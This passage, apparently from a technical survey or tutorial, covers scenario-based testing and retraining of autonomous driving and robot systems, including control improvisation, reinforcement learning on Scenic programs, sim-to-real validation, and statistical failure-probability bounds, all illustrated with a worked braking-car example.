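Training on copies of the failure image made the network worse, presumably because it overfitted to that one image. Data generated from the broadest description of the failure worked best, and narrowing the description to a shallow angle lost most of the gain. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so the difference between 82.9% and 84.0% may be due to chance. But the order of the rows is consistent with the TaxiNet result.

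### Control improvisation

In these experiments, people chose the proportion of difficult images by hand. Control improvisation is a way to state such choices as conditions and check whether any generator can meet them. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) traces the idea to software that improvises jazz melodies. The melodies have to obey the rules of the style, resemble a reference tune and differ from one performance to the next.

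Let I be the finite set of legal items and A the part of it that is also *admissible*, which for training data might mean realistic. The generator draws item x with probability D(x), and must satisfy three constraints:

- Hard constraint: every item it draws is in I.
- Soft constraint: the item is in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness: no item has a probability above a cap c. (A floor f may also apply, so that f ≤ D(x) ≤ c for every legal x.)

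Suppose a program allows 12 scenes, of which 4 are realistic, and ε = 0.25. The realistic scenes must have a total probability of at least 0.75. If each scene's probability is capped at 0.2, they can have a total of up to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so a generator exists. With a cap of 0.15, they can have at most 0.6, so no generator can satisfy the constraints. The lowest workable cap is 0.75/4, or 0.1875.

At that cap, each realistic scene has a probability of 0.1875, and the other eight share the remaining 0.25. If they share it equally, a training set of 1,600 images would contain about 300 of each realistic scene and 50 of each of the others. Drawing all 12 scenes equally often would give more variety, but only a third of the images would be realistic. An engineer who wants a cap of 0.15 has to find a fifth realistic scene or accept an ε of 0.4.

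Fremont and colleagues prove that such counting always determines whether a generator exists. Without a floor, one exists exactly when c·|I| ≥ 1 and c·|A| ≥ 1 − ε, where |I| and |A| are the numbers of items in the two sets. Counting can be hard when the sets are huge and described only by rules. Fremont and colleagues give efficient algorithms for some kinds of rules, such as deterministic finite automata, and show that other kinds make the problem intractable in general. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) extends the definition to cases where an adversary chooses some of the moves, and the three constraints must hold whatever the adversary does.

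The cap does not prevent near-copies in the training data, because a scene at 17.0 m/s and another at 17.1 m/s count as different items. Fremont and colleagues mention a minimum distance between items as an alternative, and the 2018 augmentation experiments used one. The definition also leaves the hardest decision, which scenes are realistic, to the engineer.

### Reinforcement learning on scenario programs

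Training data is harder to label for a controller than for a detector, because the simulator provides the cars' positions but not the correct action. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, but the engineer has to supply training situations and a reward.

*Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used Scenic for this in a simulated game of football. The simulator defines the possible states and actions. The Scenic program defines where the players start, how the players the learner doesn't control behave, and the reward. Together these make a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. In the experiments, the learner gained a point for scoring a goal and lost one for conceding.

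Azad and colleagues tested their learners on varied versions of the training scenarios. In one scenario, the learner reached an average goal difference of about 0.6 (the maximum was 1) when play started on the left, but failed when the same players started on the right. Performance dropped clearly in most attacking scenarios but not in most defensive ones. Azad and colleagues conjecture that the wider range of starting positions in the defensive scenarios helped. This is plausible but untested, since the two groups of scenarios also differ in the skill they require.

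They also fixed a weakness in an existing player. It won full games by about seven goals on average, but its average goal difference was only 0.1 in a scenario with unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal. After they trained it further on a mirror image of that scenario, its result on the original rose to 0.67. This is better evidence than if they had trained it on the test scenario itself. But the comparison covers only this one situation, and does not show whether the player still won full games by seven goals.

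A scenario program can also supply examples for a learner to imitate. Azad and colleagues wrote simple Scenic policies for five difficult scenarios and recorded 8,000 samples from each. Learners that first imitated these samples and then practised did much better than learners that only practised in three of the scenarios, and about equally well in the other two.

In this work, people noticed the failure and wrote the scenario. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses a falsifier to do both during training. The learner steers a ship that has to give way to another under the international collision rules, which the paper expresses in signal temporal logic. In each round, a search varies the other ship's movements to make the learner break a rule. The other ship has to obey its own rules, so that the learner is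 at fault when it fails.

The rules apply only once an encounter has begun, so a search could be wasted on ships that never meet. Müller and colleagues therefore score the two halves of each rule separately. The search first looks for scenarios that produce an encounter, then for ones in which the learner responds wrongly. The learner trains on random draws from a fixed-size pool in which new scenarios replace the oldest, so a scenario may be removed before the learner has mastered it. In experiments with two ships on the open sea, Müller and colleagues report more consistent compliance with the rules.

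A learner that fails every attempt at a scenario gets little useful feedback, so the scenarios it handles worst are not always the best ones to train on. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025), a teacher program generates new scenarios or alters stored ones, and keeps those the learner can learn the most from.

### A training loop for recent driving models

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to large pretrained models that take in images and instructions and plan a car's path. In their main scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They reconstruct real streets from recorded drives, insert the vehicle and the pedestrian, and use a hand-written expert driver to supply the correct path.

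Luo and colleagues sort the scenarios into four groups by how much time remains before a collision when the pedestrian becomes visible. Each group's share of the next batch is proportional to its failure rate, with a small minimum rate so that no group disappears. For example, if the groups fail in 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% of cases and the minimum rate is 5%, the next 400 scenarios would divide into 229, 114, 38 and 19. They mix this new data with the original driving data and accept a retrained model only if its error on real driving images has grown by no more than 10%.

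Each scenario also has a *control*, the same street and parked vehicle without the pedestrian. After five rounds, the collision-free rate on a separate test set rose from 0.26 to 0.58 for the model AutoVLA and from 0.39 to 0.77 for ReCogDrive. Unnecessary braking in the controls stayed at or below 1.3%. When Luo and colleagues left the controls out of the training data, the collision-free rate reached 0.94, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. This would have looked like their best result if the test had not included controls.

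Despite the good figures, both models had learned only to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, and they still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. A requirement that covers only collisions would not capture this difference, and neither would a training loop based on that requirement.

With equal training budgets, the method's collision rate was about 10% lower than that of the strongest alternative, a modest gain given the added complexity. Training on stop signs was also less effective for models that had already trained on pedestrians. The rate of stopping before the line reached 0.90 for AutoVLA and 0.67 for ReCogDrive when stop-sign training started from the original models, but only 0.60 and 0.36 when it started from the pedestrian-trained ones. The pedestrian-trained models did keep most of what they had learned about pedestrians.

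*SPHINX* (2026) retrains a driving model on its original data plus feasible scenarios that target diagnosed weaknesses. *F4R* (2026), a method for robot arms, concentrates simulated training around diagnosed failures. The paper suggests that varying everything at random may dilute training on the failures that matter.

### Retesting the braking car

Suppose the engineers retrain the invented car's detector with a good mixture of foggy images, and it now responds at 45 m in fog instead of 30 m. The margin in fog becomes 45 − 0.5v − v²/12 − 2, which reaches zero when v² + 6v = 516, or at about 19.9 m/s. Failures now occur only in fog between that speed and 20 m/s, in about 0.04% of runs, down from 2.2%. Even at 20 m/s the car no longer crashes, but it stops 1.7 m from the other car, just short of the required 2 m.

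The repair is a large improvement, but it makes the remaining failures much harder to find. A tester needed about 135 random runs before the repair to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and needs nearly 7,000 after it. Rerunning the old counterexamples may not reveal a failure either. If the engineers have 30 counterexamples spread evenly over the old failure region, there is about a 55% chance that all 30 now pass.

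The search therefore has to start again with the new detector. The old results can guide it toward the highest speeds in fog. But the score has changed everywhere, including where the car used to pass, so the new search should also cover clear air.

### How retraining goes wrong

Suppose the same retraining reduces the detection distance in clear air from 50 m to 40 m. The car then fails in clear air above about 18.6 m/s. Because 95% of runs are in clear air, the overall failure rate rises to almost 14%, six times the rate before the retraining. If the car were tested only in fog, the retraining would appear successful. The usual safeguards are to keep the original data in the training set, as most of the methods above do, and to test on ordinary scenes after every round.

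A network can also learn the renderer's artifacts. In the 2018 experiments, the generator pasted cars onto photographs, so a detector might learn to detect the edges of the pasted area. It would then score well on every image from that generator despite having learned little about cars. Rendered fog could cause the same problem if it were always the same shade of grey. Varying such details helps, but the variation should suit the camera. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* argues that training inputs need to reflect the statistics of the target sensor, including its noise.

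Testing a component on the model that produced its training data is the hardest mistake to notice. New random samples from the same program are new images, but they share the program's assumptions. Luo and colleagues partly avoid this by using different streets for training and testing, though the inserted pedestrians and vehicles still come from the same process. In the braking example, the retrained car passes 99.96% of new runs of the program. But the program still leaves out wet roads, so neither the training set nor the test can reveal failures on them.

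## Checking simulated failures against the real world

All the braking car's results so far, including the 99.96% of runs that it passes after retraining, assume that the simulated fog and brakes match real ones. If they don't, the simulator can produce a *false alarm*, which is a failure that would not happen on the road, or a *missed failure*, which is a real failure that never appears in simulation. Each part of the simulator can cause either error:

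| Gap | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Rendered fog hides a car that a real camera would show | Rendered images lack the glare or noise that confuses the detector |
| Physical dynamics | Simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones | Simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones |
| Behaviour of others | A simulated driver stops dead for no reason | Simulated drivers always give way |

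With the original detector, the simulated car fails in fog above 15.6 m/s. Suppose real fog is thinner than rendered fog, so the detector responds at 40 m instead of 30 m. The real car then fails only above 18.6 m/s, and every simulated failure below that speed is a false alarm. Suppose instead that the rendered fog is accurate but the real brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². The real car then also fails in clear air above about 19.6 m/s. The simulator would miss all of these clear-air failures, which would occur in about 4% of all runs, compared with the 2.2% of runs that fail in simulation.

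False alarms waste time, but missed failures are more dangerous, since engineers mostly investigate the runs that fail.

### Separating images from physics

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the first two gaps with a small model car that drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. The study tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a second driving system that plans a path after detecting obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with light.

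Each system drove in a simulator and on the real track. It also drove in two mixtures of these. In the first, the real car moved around the room while its software received simulated sensor data that matched its position. In the second, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted. The table shows how many runs failed:

| System and track | Real track | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, real data with simulated obstacles |
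|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The failures in the first row are false alarms caused by the simulated images. Putting the real car in the loop changed nothing, while using real images removed every failure. The simulated physics was also wrong, but this did not cause the false alarms. At the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small.

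The other two rows show failures that the simulation missed. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the LiDAR system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight runs passed on the real track too. Faulty perception had therefore caused the real failures, and the simulated LiDAR data was too clean to reproduce them.

The counts are small, and the camera network had trained on real images only, which probably made the simulated ones harder for it. A network trained on rendered images might show the opposite pattern. The obstacles also stood still, so the study provides no evidence about the behaviour of other road users. (Its term "behavior gap" refers to the tested car's own driving.)

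### The 2020 track study

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures from a scenario program on a full-sized car. They used a Lincoln MKZ with LiDAR, cameras and satellite positioning, running version 3.5 of the Apollo driving software. They ran the tests at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, which they had recreated in the LGSVL simulator from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

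In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program fixed both starting positions and the pedestrian's speed of 1 m/s. It drew three values uniformly: a delay of 7 to 15 seconds before the pedestrian starts, a walk of 4 to 7 m before the hesitation, and a hesitation of 1 to 3 seconds. The requirement was

G(dist > 2.5)

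where dist is the distance in metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre and the sides are 0.95 m from it, so a pedestrian beside the car can violate the requirement without being in danger.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against the three features and found one main cluster of failures, plus others at long delays that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. They chose two failing cases from the main cluster, three passing cases close to failures ("marginal"), and two passing cases surrounded by other passes ("safe").

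On the track, a motorised pulley moved a pedestrian dummy. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half a day for around 25 runs, or roughly two and a half person-hours per run.

| Prediction from simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Runs that violated the requirement |
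|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation correctly predicted the track result for 5 of the 8 runs it counted as unsafe and 14 of the 15 it counted as passes. The five violations are stronger evidence that simulation predicts track results than the 14 passes are. About 98% of the simulated cases passed, so cases picked at random might well have passed on the track too. If the track had the simulator's failure rate, a tester picking cases at random would need about 50 runs to see one violation.

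### What 23 runs can establish

If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to what happened on the track, the chance that at least five of the six violations would occur in the eight runs predicted to be unsafe would be less than 1%. So the simulation did help to find real failures, but how often it is right remains very uncertain. Five violations in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%, and one in the 15 runs predicted to be safe with a rate from 0.2% to 32%. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent, and all eight unsafe runs came from two similar cases in one scenario.

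In the marginal case that failed, the car and pedestrian never came closer than 5.85 m in simulation, which is more than the 5.45 m in one of the safe cases. On the track, they came within 1.94 m of each other in one of three runs. The robustness value alone would have ranked this case as safer than that safe case, but its position near known failures gave a better warning.

Even when a simulated test and its real-world counterpart both fail, the causes may differ. In tests by Fremont and colleagues, two runs of the same unsafe case failed for different reasons. In one, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second and the car hit the dummy. In the other, Apollo's planner switched between yielding and going ahead. Of the six violations in total, they attributed four to planning, one to perception and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

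They also compared simulated and real trajectories. For four track runs with accurate position records, they extracted the dummy's actual delay and movements and simulated each run five times with those values. This removed the error from starting the dummy by hand. They measured the distance between trajectories in two ways. The *Skorokhod* distance is the worst deviation in position or timing, so a 1 m shift at one point gives a distance of 1, as does a 1 s delay throughout. *Dynamic time warping*, in its normalised form, gives the average deviation along the whole trajectory.

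| Comparison of the car's trajectories | Skorokhod distance | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|
| Track against simulation | 5.05 to 10.88 | 0.90 to 1.39 |
| Simulation against simulation | 1.11 to 3.67 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope properly. The second row is not zero because Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, behaved differently from run to run.

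Engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the track if the Skorokhod distance were small enough, but the distances here are too large. Even if the only deviation from the simulation were 5 m in the car's position, the simulated distance between the car and the pedestrian would have to be more than 7.5 m to guarantee 2.5 m on the track. It was no more than 5.95 m in any of the seven cases.

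### Searching recorded data for the same situation

Companies already have large collections of recorded drives, with labels that give the position and type of each object. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy et al., 2021) proposes searching these collections for real scenes that match a scenario program. Engineers can then run the detector on the matching images and see whether the simulated failure recurs.

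A labelled scene matches a program if the program could have generated it. For example, a program might place a stopped car 30 to 60 m ahead of the tested car in the same lane. The search first assigns a recorded object to each object in the program. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether the program allows the tested car's recorded position, fixes that position, and checks the next feature the same way. If any check fails, the search tries another assignment. A program that placed the stopped car at exactly 60 m, like the earlier braking program, would match almost no recorded scenes, so a program used for searching needs ranges.

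The 2021 experiment used five scenarios and 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Three people also searched the images by hand. The algorithm found all 49 matches that the three agreed on, plus 20 more. Twelve of those 20 were matches the people had missed, and eight were wrong because of labelling errors, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was labelled as being in the junction. The algorithm took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario. Together, the five scenarios took it longer than the roughly one hour a person needed, but it ran unattended.

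*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to recordings over time. Each behaviour in the program is translated into a state machine whose states are simple actions such as "follow lane" and "change lane". The algorithm steps through the recording and keeps only the states that agree with what each road user did. The recording matches if at least one state remains for every object throughout a chosen number of steps. If the program draws a random trigger distance between 1 and 15 m, for example, a car 10 m from the obstacle is consistent with the program whether it stays in its lane or changes lanes.

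On 20 short videos, this algorithm gave 16 correct answers, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and nine for Claude 3.5. The comparison is uneven because the algorithm received finished labels, while the two models had to identify the right objects from the video alone. Both models date from 2024, and 20 videos are too few to show that the algorithm is more accurate. Its speed advantage is more convincing. The algorithm took about 0.06 seconds, compared with 41 and 6 seconds for the two models, though producing the labels also takes time. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects, and a search with eight objects exceeded the 10-second limit.

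Both experiments measured only how well the algorithms find matching data, not whether a simulated failure recurred on that data. Such a check also depends on what the labels contain. The 2021 method ignores features that the labels lack, and the nuScenes labels in that experiment covered only position, heading and type. A search for the braking car's failure would therefore ignore the fog and return mostly clear-air scenes, and the detector's success on them could be mistaken for proof that the fog failure was a false alarm.

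Recorded data is also open-loop, so it can test the detector but not the whole car. Engineers can partly get around this by measuring the detector on recordings and putting the result back into the simulation. For example, if the detector responds at 36 m in real fog, the braking car's failures begin at 17.4 m/s instead of 15.6 m/s. When a search finds no matching recordings, engineers can neither confirm nor refute the failure, but they know which situation to record next.

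### Agreement between simulators

Checking failures in a second simulator is cheaper than checking them on a track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports how often lane-keeping failures also occurred in other simulators. On average, 47% did when the search used one simulator, 65% when separate searches in two simulators exchanged and merged their results, and 70% when every candidate ran in both during the search. With the same pair of simulators, however, the joint search reached 99% for one driving system and only 25% for another.

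The paper assumes, without testing on a vehicle, that a failure in all three of its simulators is a real defect, but simulators can share an error. In experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the pure simulation and the real car with simulated images agreed on all five failures of the camera network, and all five were false alarms because both setups used the same rendering. Requiring agreement can also discard a real failure that only the better simulator reproduces.

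### Building the simulator from recordings

Another option is to narrow the gap by building the simulator from real data. The copy of GoMentum Station reproduced the surroundings in detail, but the simulated and real trajectories still differed by several metres. Newer methods use neural networks to make rendered images look real. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these can add artifacts or invent objects, take more computing time, and leave errors in the physics uncorrected.

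A learned environment model replaces the physics as well. In *Environment Imitation*, Shin, Shin and Bae (2022) trained a network to predict what a vehicle senses next from its recent sensor readings and steering commands. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so errors can accumulate. At 25 steps per second, an error of 1 mm per step in the same direction adds up to 25 cm after ten seconds. They therefore used imitation learning. One version of the training also runs the model in a loop with the vehicle's controller and rewards realistic sequences.

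Less than 30 seconds of recorded driving was reportedly enough to learn accurate models. But the vehicle was a LEGO robot following the edge of a black area on paper, and its environment consisted of a single brightness value. A model learned from a few ordinary drives also has little basis for predicting a rare failure.

### Correcting the failure rate

Physical tests can in principle correct a simulated failure rate. Let s be the share of simulated runs that fail, a the share of those failures that recur physically, and b the share of simulated passes that fail physically. The real failure rate is then

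s · a + (1 − s) · b

The figures from the track study give 0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067, or nearly 8%, four times the simulated rate. Most of this comes from b, which is based on a single violation. The researchers also chose ten of the 15 predicted passes because they were close to failures, so b is probably too high for ordinary passes. The correction is valid only if testers draw cases at random from the simulated failures and from the simulated passes, and it needs many more tests of passes than most track budgets allow.

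### Choosing which failures to test physically

At more than two hours of work per track run, most simulated failures will never reach a track. The evidence above suggests this order of work:

1. Repeat each counterexample in the simulator. Fremont and colleagues expect failures that vary little between repetitions to transfer better. Large variation may itself point to a fault in the driving software.
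2. Group the failures into regions and choose a few cases from each.
3. Rerun each case with the true positions of objects in place of the detector's output. If the failure disappears, check the detector on matching recordings first. If it remains, images are not needed to explain it, and the case is a good candidate for the track.
4. Try the remaining cases in a second simulator. Move those that fail in both up the list, but don't drop the others.
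5. Rank the regions by probability and likely harm. Record any that the equipment cannot reproduce as unchecked.
6. For each region, test one case well inside it, one just outside its edge and one far away. Repeat each case, measure the speeds and timings that actually occurred, and simulate again with those values.

For the braking car, a perfect detector removes the failures in fog, so the engineers would start with recordings of stopped cars in fog. They can test the brakes separately on a dry track in clear air, using a soft target and software that withholds the detection until the car is 30 m from the target. The simulation predicts that the car will hit the target at about 8.5 m/s from a starting speed of 18 m/s, and stop with 3.75 m to spare from 15 m/s. The engineers should also run the car at 20 m/s with normal detection at 50 m, although it passes this test in simulation. If the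 real brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s², it will need the full 50 m to stop, and the run will reveal a failure that the simulation didn't predict.

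## Stating what the tests support

After testing the braking car, the engineers may report that they found a failure, that they searched and found none, or that the failure probability is below some value p with confidence c. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

A single failing run is enough to show that the simulated car can fail, but not how often it fails. How the testers chose the run doesn't matter for showing that a failure is possible, because anyone can repeat the run with the same features and random seeds.

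"We searched and found none" describes the search effort but puts no limit on the failure probability. For instance, 1,000 runs of the original braking car that vary only the speed in clear air can all pass, even though the car fails in fog. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize test generators that follow a score, because they offer no formal guarantee of coverage.

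A claim about probability needs independent samples from the environment model. The testers must draw every situation with the model's own probabilities, and the result of one run must not affect the choice of the next. Every run then has the same unknown probability of failing, like tosses of one biased coin. The formulas below do not apply to runs from an active sampler, even after importance-sampling reweighting.

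### The bound from clean runs

If the car fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a confidence level c and finds the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

A car with a higher failure probability would produce a clean result even less often. With 1,000 clean runs and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.46%. It is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clean runs, so getting it below 0.01% takes about 46,000 of them, or 32 days of simulation at one minute per run. The 99% describes the method, which over many repetitions gives a bound that is too low at most 1% of the time.

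The retrained braking car fails in about 0.04% of runs, so a test of 1,000 random runs finds no failures about 65% of the time. The tester would then report a failure probability below 0.46%. This bound is correct but ten times the actual rate, and the result would not justify saying that the car has no faults left.

When some runs fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n runs, with δ = 1 − c, it is

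[B(δ/2, k, n − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2, k + 1, n − k)]

where B(q, α, β) is the value below which a random number from the Beta(α, β) distribution falls with probability q. (If k is 0, the lower end is 0.) For example, 22 failures in 1,000 runs give an interval from 1.4% to 3.3% with 95% confidence. A tester who needs only an upper bound uses B(c, k + 1, n − k), which reduces to the earlier formula when k is 0. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the 99% bound from 0.46% to 0.66%.

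In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval because its true coverage never falls below the stated confidence. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. If no run fails, the rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval implies that failure is impossible. The original braking car has a 33% chance of passing 50 random runs, and whenever it did, the Wald interval would wrongly imply that it cannot fail. The Okamoto bound is always valid, but it needs about 109,000 clean runs to give the 0.46% upper bound on the failure rate that Clopper-Pearson gives after 1,000.

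Budde and colleagues also warn against recomputing the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. The width depends on the failures seen so far, so stopping this way biases the results, and the intervals miss the true value too often. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem.

Retraining can cause a similar error. Suppose the engineers train 20 detectors, each of which makes the car fail in 0.5% of runs, and keep one that passes all 1,000 test runs. Each detector has a 0.7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. The engineers can avoid this error by testing the chosen detector on a fresh batch of runs.

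### Proving one part and testing the rest

The formula for the margin already shows that the braking car never fails in clear air, so about 950 of every 1,000 random runs add nothing. The tester can require fog in the scenario program and spend every run there:

| Use of 1,000 runs on the retrained car | Chance of finding the remaining failures | Bound on the overall failure probability if every run passes |
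|---|---|---|
| The whole program | 35% | 0.46% |
| Fog only, with the formula covering clear air | 99.98% | 0.023% |

The second bound is 20 times lower because fog occurs in 5% of situations (0.05 × 0.46% = 0.023%). For this car, the foggy runs would almost certainly reveal the failures above 19.9 m/s instead.

Real projects have no such formula for the whole car, but engineers can often prove a property of a simple part or rely on a supplier's guarantee. ScenicProver, a tool that Vin and colleagues built on Scenic, combines these proofs and guarantees with simulation.

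### How ScenicProver combines evidence

The user first divides the system into components with declared inputs and outputs. Some may be readable code and others black boxes. The user then writes *contracts* for them. A contract is a pair (A, G), which means that the component guarantees G whenever the assumption A holds. For example, a radar's contract might guarantee an accurate distance whenever the car in front is wide enough. ScenicProver looks for a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies each contract, using three kinds of evidence:

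- **Tests.** The tool simulates a fixed number of situations from a Scenic program and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.
- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The bound is 100% if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence, based for instance on a sensor maker's specifications.

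Suppose the perception system satisfies its contract with a probability of at least p₁, and the brakes satisfy theirs with at least p₂. At least one of them fails in at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) of runs, so both work with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, however the failures are related. The confidence levels are multiplied, which requires independent evidence. That requirement matters little here, because multiplying two confidence levels of 99.9% gives 99.8%, and adding the two chances of error, which doesn't require independence, gives almost exactly the same result.

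Adding failure probabilities can overestimate the risk when one component acts repeatedly. If a filter for personal data misses something in 1% of calls and a software agent calls it three times, the sum is 3%, but if the filter always fails on the same inputs, the true probability is 1%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) combines the probabilities by solving an optimisation problem over the possible relations between failures, so an engineer who knows that errors are correlated can add that information.

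Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule called *weak merge* for two contracts that cover different conditions. The merged contract assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. If p₁ is the bound where A₁ holds and p₂ the bound where it does not, the merged bound is

p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁))

In the braking example, A₁ is clear air. If none of the foggy runs failed, the result would be 1 × 0.95 + 0.9954 × 0.05 = 0.99977, the same 0.023% failure bound as before. For a complicated program, P(A₁) may be unknown. ScenicProver therefore draws scenes from the whole program, counts a scene as a pass if the proven contract applies to it, and simulates only the others. The 1,000 foggy simulations would come from about 20,000 scenes, and 20,000 results without a failure also give a bound of 0.023%. The rule saves time only when the starting scene shows which contract applies, as it does for weather.

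### Two case studies

The first case study is a car that must stay more than 5 m from the car in front. It estimates the distance as the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's guarantee applies when the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. Both guarantees apply in 35% of scenes, which leaves 65% to test.

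The second is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, but move closer to either when it is far away. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based position estimate. Its sensor and motion guarantees all apply in the 53% of scenes where satellite reception is good and the wind is moderate.

Vin and colleagues compared the weak merge with testing in all conditions, and allowed each method 8 hours:

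| Case | Method | Completed simulations | Failures | Scenes passed without simulation | Lower bound on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Tests in all conditions | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Braking | Weak merge | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone | Tests in all conditions | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone | Weak merge | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The confidence is 99.8% for braking and 99.9% for the drone. No drone run failed under either method, so the zero-failure formula reproduces both drone bounds. One bound is higher because the weak merge added 1,980 passes that took no simulation time, not because the drone became safer. Tests alone would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same bound.

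In the braking study, the weak merge gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other method did after 8 hours. But both methods tested whether the distance estimate stayed within 0.1 m of the truth, rather than directly testing whether the car kept its distance. They then subtracted one percentage point because the brakes were assumed to work in 99% of runs. A brief error of 0.2 m counts as a failure even if the car stops in time, so a direct test of the whole car might have given a higher baseline.

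The braking counts also raise a doubt about the sensor guarantees. Across all conditions, 6.1% of runs failed. If the guarantees held in the simulator, every failure would be in the other 65% of scenes, and more than 9% of the runs there would fail. Only 5.4% did, and the difference is too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke its guarantee in good conditions. If so, part of the improvement depends on an assumption that was false even in simulation.

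Vin and colleagues describe both studies as somewhat simplified. The braking system's camera reading is the true distance plus a small random error, so the simulations include no images and no neural network. The drone's position estimates are also true positions with added errors. The sensor guarantees stand in for specifications a manufacturer might provide. The braking study also assumes a perfect speedometer and a car that starts at rest. The results apply to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the differences between simulation and reality to future work.

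Writing the braking proofs by hand took significant time, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Using AI to write the proofs is safe in one respect, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs. But neither tool checks whether a contract describes what the engineer intended.

### Dependence on the environment model

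All these figures hold only relative to the environment model. If everyone actually drove at 20 m/s in fog, for example, the retrained braking car would fail in every foggy run, or 5% of all runs instead of 0.04%. More runs of the same program would not reveal the discrepancy.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, advises checking whether the distribution behind a guarantee arises naturally from the problem or was constructed by an analyst. For example, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) seeks guarantees over starting states that it samples uniformly from a region. Such a guarantee describes the region as a whole, but it doesn't describe the failure rate in use unless real starting states are distributed the same way.

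*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses the dependence as an implication. If a guarantee holds for the model, and the assumptions connecting the model to the real system also hold, then the guarantee holds for the real system. If an assumption fails, the result may still be true of the model but should not be trusted for the real system. The paper collects 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Few of those papers stated their assumptions in a precise, testable form. Conditions on sensing and perception were often vague, and assumptions about neural networks were rarely explicit.

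Engineers can monitor the assumptions during operation. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the outputs of several monitors to estimate the chance that a verified guarantee currently applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) verifies a model that gives probabilities as ranges, then checks whether data from the deployed system still fits those ranges. For the braking car, a fleet's records might show fog on 8% of trips instead of 5%, which would raise the 0.023% bound to 0.037%. But the records would cover wet roads only if someone had thought to track them.

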